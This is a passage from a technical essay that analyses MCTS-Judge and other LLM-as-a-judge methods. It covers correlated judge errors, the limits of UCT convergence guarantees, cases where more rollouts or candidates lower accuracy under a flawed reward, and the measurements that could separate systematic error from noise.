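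Yang and colleagues predicted such results well with a model in which each item has its own probability of a correct verdict. These probabilities follow a beta distribution whose spread depends on the correlation. At a correlation of 0.95, nearly all the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so the judge is almost always right about some items and almost always wrong about others. On LLMBar, the model's predictions were typically within 0.8 percentage points of the jury's actual accuracy, while predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by 7.8 points.

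The 100 programs in the earlier example imply a correlation of only 0.11, and voting helps much more at that level than at any of these measured correlations. High correlations also help explain why Wen and colleagues saw no further gain after five votes in their test of instruction following.

MCTS-Judge simulates each test seven times. If tracing errors were as correlated as the Qwen3 verdicts, the seven runs would provide about as much information as 1.05 independent runs. The true figure may be higher, because tracing a program gives more opportunities for random mistakes than choosing between two answers, but Wang and colleagues don't report it.

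### What UCT's guarantee promises

Kocsis and Szepesvári showed that, with enough search, UCT converges on the option at the root with the highest expected reward, which may not be the correct one. Their result requires a fixed maximum depth, a fixed number of options at each step and rewards between 0 and 1. The exploration bonus must also be large enough for the depth of the tree, and the average reward under each option must settle down as the search goes on.

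Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, point out that the original convergence proof treats certain quantities as independent when they are not, because choices lower in the tree depend on earlier rollouts. They proved convergence for a modified rule, in which the bonus grows with the fourth root of the parent's visits instead of the square root of their logarithm. MCTS-Judge uses the original logarithmic bonus.

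Even if the convergence guarantee held, we could infer little from it about a search with only eight rollouts. *Convex Regularization in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) gives the rate of convergence as 1/t, where t is the number of rollouts, but convergence can be far slower on unfavourable trees. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, analyse a tree with two options at each node, where the best reward lies at the end of one long path and every earlier exit gives a smaller one. At a depth of 16, the number of rollouts UCT needs to reach the best reward has more than 30 billion digits, although it would be easy to try all 65,536 paths one by one.

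The guarantee also applies only to the choice at the root, which in MCTS-Judge is whether to run or skip a particular check. The theorem doesn't cover the final verdict, which comes from a weighted random draw among complete trajectories.

#### More rollouts with a wrong reward

The more basic problem is that the guarantee takes the reward as given. The analysis by Shah and colleagues makes this visible. After n rollouts, the error in the estimated value at the root is at most

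δε₀ + O(n^(−1/2))

Here ε₀ is the error in the values at the ends of the tree, and δ is a factor below 1 that doesn't depend on n. More rollouts shrink only the second term. In that setting, later rewards count for less than earlier ones, which also reduces the effect of errors at the ends. MCTS-Judge gives its whole reward at the end without discounting it, so an error in the reward presumably carries through in full.

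An invented example shows how this can affect a verdict. A program has one fault, and the search has two branches. One branch always ends in the right verdict, "incorrect", and the other always ends in "correct". Each rollout draws three stored tests, and only one stored test exposes the fault. The model traces every test perfectly.

A draw includes the revealing test 60% of the time with five stored tests, but only 30% with ten. The table shows how often the branch with the right verdict has the higher average reward, assuming the branches share the rollouts equally and a coin toss settles ties.

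| Rollouts | Five stored tests | Ten stored tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 30% |
| 8 | 71% | 13% |
| 20 | 81% | 3% |
| 100 | 98% | under 0.1% |

More rollouts make the right verdict more likely with five stored tests, but with ten they make the wrong verdict nearly certain, even though the reward was wrong in only 70% of rollouts. UCT would split the rollouts unequally but favour the same branch in the long run. Running all ten tests in every rollout would fix this. Even one rollout would then expose the fault, whereas a hundred rollouts with three tests each would almost certainly still give the wrong verdict.

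### When more candidates make the choice worse

In the example with ten tests, extra computation lowers accuracy. Halder and Pehlevan (2026; first released in December 2025) derive a similar effect in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, using a model simple enough to solve on paper. Their analysis concerns a judge that chooses among outputs, so it applies only by analogy to verdicts reached by search.

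In their model, a system learns to predict a number from noisy examples. It draws k predictions for a new case, and a judge scores each one by how close it is to the number the judge believes is right:

reward = −(prediction − judge's target)²

The system then picks one prediction at random, favouring those with higher rewards. The temperature setting determines how strongly it favours them. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the prediction with the highest reward.

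If the judge's target is close to the truth, drawing more predictions always reduces the error. With a perfect judge and a temperature of zero, the error eventually falls in proportion to 1/k², where k is the number of predictions. If the target is far enough from the truth, the error falls until k reaches some best value and then rises.

An even simpler case shows why. Suppose the predictions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the true value is 0.5, and the judge always picks the largest number. With one prediction, the average squared error is 1.25. Picking the largest of three lowers it to 0.68, because the predictions are too low on average and the judge's preference for large numbers offsets this. Picking the largest of ten raises the error to 1.42, and the largest of 100 raises it to 4.2, because the largest prediction in a bigger pool tends to be further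 above the true value.

Halder and Pehlevan tested the prediction on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B wrote the answers and Mistral-7B judged them with a simple prompt. The error was lowest at a finite number of answers, as predicted. With a much better judge, a process reward model for mathematics, the error kept falling almost steadily as the number of answers grew. They describe the agreement with the theory as qualitative. The theory covers only independent samples, not a search in which early results guide later ones.

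They also found that a moderate temperature can work better than always taking the highest reward, because following the reward less strictly limits the damage when the judge is wrong. The random draw at the end of MCTS-Judge may offer some of the same protection.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, studied beam search, in which early scores steer later steps. When each method produced one solution per problem, search guided by a process reward model solved over 20% more GSM8K problems than plain sampling. By 16 solutions, guided search had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5%. On harder problems from the MATH benchmark, it trailed by almost 30%.

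They counted a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions was right. This favours plain sampling, which produces more varied solutions, and a user would still have to find the right one. The cause they identified is relevant anyway. In searches guided by another kind of verifier, 77–89% of failures occurred because the verifier discarded every partial solution that could have led to the right answer.

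UCT never permanently discards a branch, so it can recover from an unlucky early score, but not from a reward that is wrong every time.

### Search can change which errors a judge makes

These limits apply to repeating the same judgment. MCTS-Judge also uses narrower questions and traces the program on particular inputs, so it may correctly judge a program that the base model always misjudges when asked directly. A judge that always accepts `same_chars` as a correct anagram check will still accept it after 100 votes, but tracing it on "aab" and "ab" could expose the fault.

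In a case from Buvanesh and colleagues, a systematic error largely disappeared in this way. One mathematics solution assumed that three numbers were greater than 1, although the problem required only that they be positive. GPT-OSS-20B gave this solution 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 attempts when judging it alone, but only 1 or 2 in 17 of 20 attempts when judging it in random groups of four. In one group, the solutions disagreed about the final answer, which led the model to examine the assumption.

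Scoring solutions together also reduced bias on average, but on code, groups of eight showed more bias than smaller groups. Using a different judge helped too. When GPT-OSS-20B replaced Qwen3.5-4B as the judge of Qwen's own solutions, the share of problems solved rose from 57.0% to 71.6% on code and from 67.6% to 75.0% on mathematics. In MCTS-Judge, the tests from GPT-4o may help a small base model in a similar way.

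Adding a different source can help more than asking the same model again. By the formula for effective votes, two sources whose errors correlate at 0.2 are worth 1.67 votes, more than any number of repeated verdicts from the Qwen3 or MiniMax models.

The MCTS-Judge ablation also fits this reply. Changing only the reward, from the model's own votes to simulated execution, raised accuracy from 65% to 78%. But simulated execution adds GPT-4o's tests, many more runs, and a new kind of check, so the gain may come from both fewer systematic errors and less random noise.

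New judging procedures don't always help. In Kohli's study, asking the judges to reason step by step raised their error correlation from 0.391 to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had judges write their own rubric before comparing answers. This reduced contradictions between the two orders of a pair by 16.1% and across whole sets of answers by 11.0%. The judges became more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, because a judge can apply a bad rubric consistently.

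#### Measurements that would settle it

Testing the reply requires programs with known correctness and repeated runs of the complete procedure. Researchers could judge each program 20 times with MCTS-Judge, and 20 times with a majority of direct or CodeJudge verdicts that uses the same amount of computation. If a method is wrong in a share p̂ of R runs, an unbiased estimate of its squared bias on that program is

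p̂² − p̂(1 − p̂) / (R − 1)

A lower average for MCTS-Judge would show that it reduces systematic error and doesn't just average out noise. The researchers should also count how many programs go from being nearly always misjudged to mostly judged correctly, and how many go the other way. With 100 programs, the MCTS-Judge runs would take up to 960,000 calls to the base model, or about 120,000 if the system reuses its results fully.

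The same runs could measure how strongly the errors of simulated execution correlate with those of the vote among the checks. The lower the correlation, the more the two can correct each other, and the more MCTS-Judge could gain from running both.

Another useful experiment would record how often simulated execution is right about each program, then increase the number of rollouts. Wang and colleagues varied the rollouts but reported only overall accuracy. If the search mainly follows its reward, more rollouts should raise accuracy on programs where simulated execution is usually right and lower it where simulated execution is usually wrong. If accuracy stays the same on the programs where it is usually wrong, the checks are overriding the reward.
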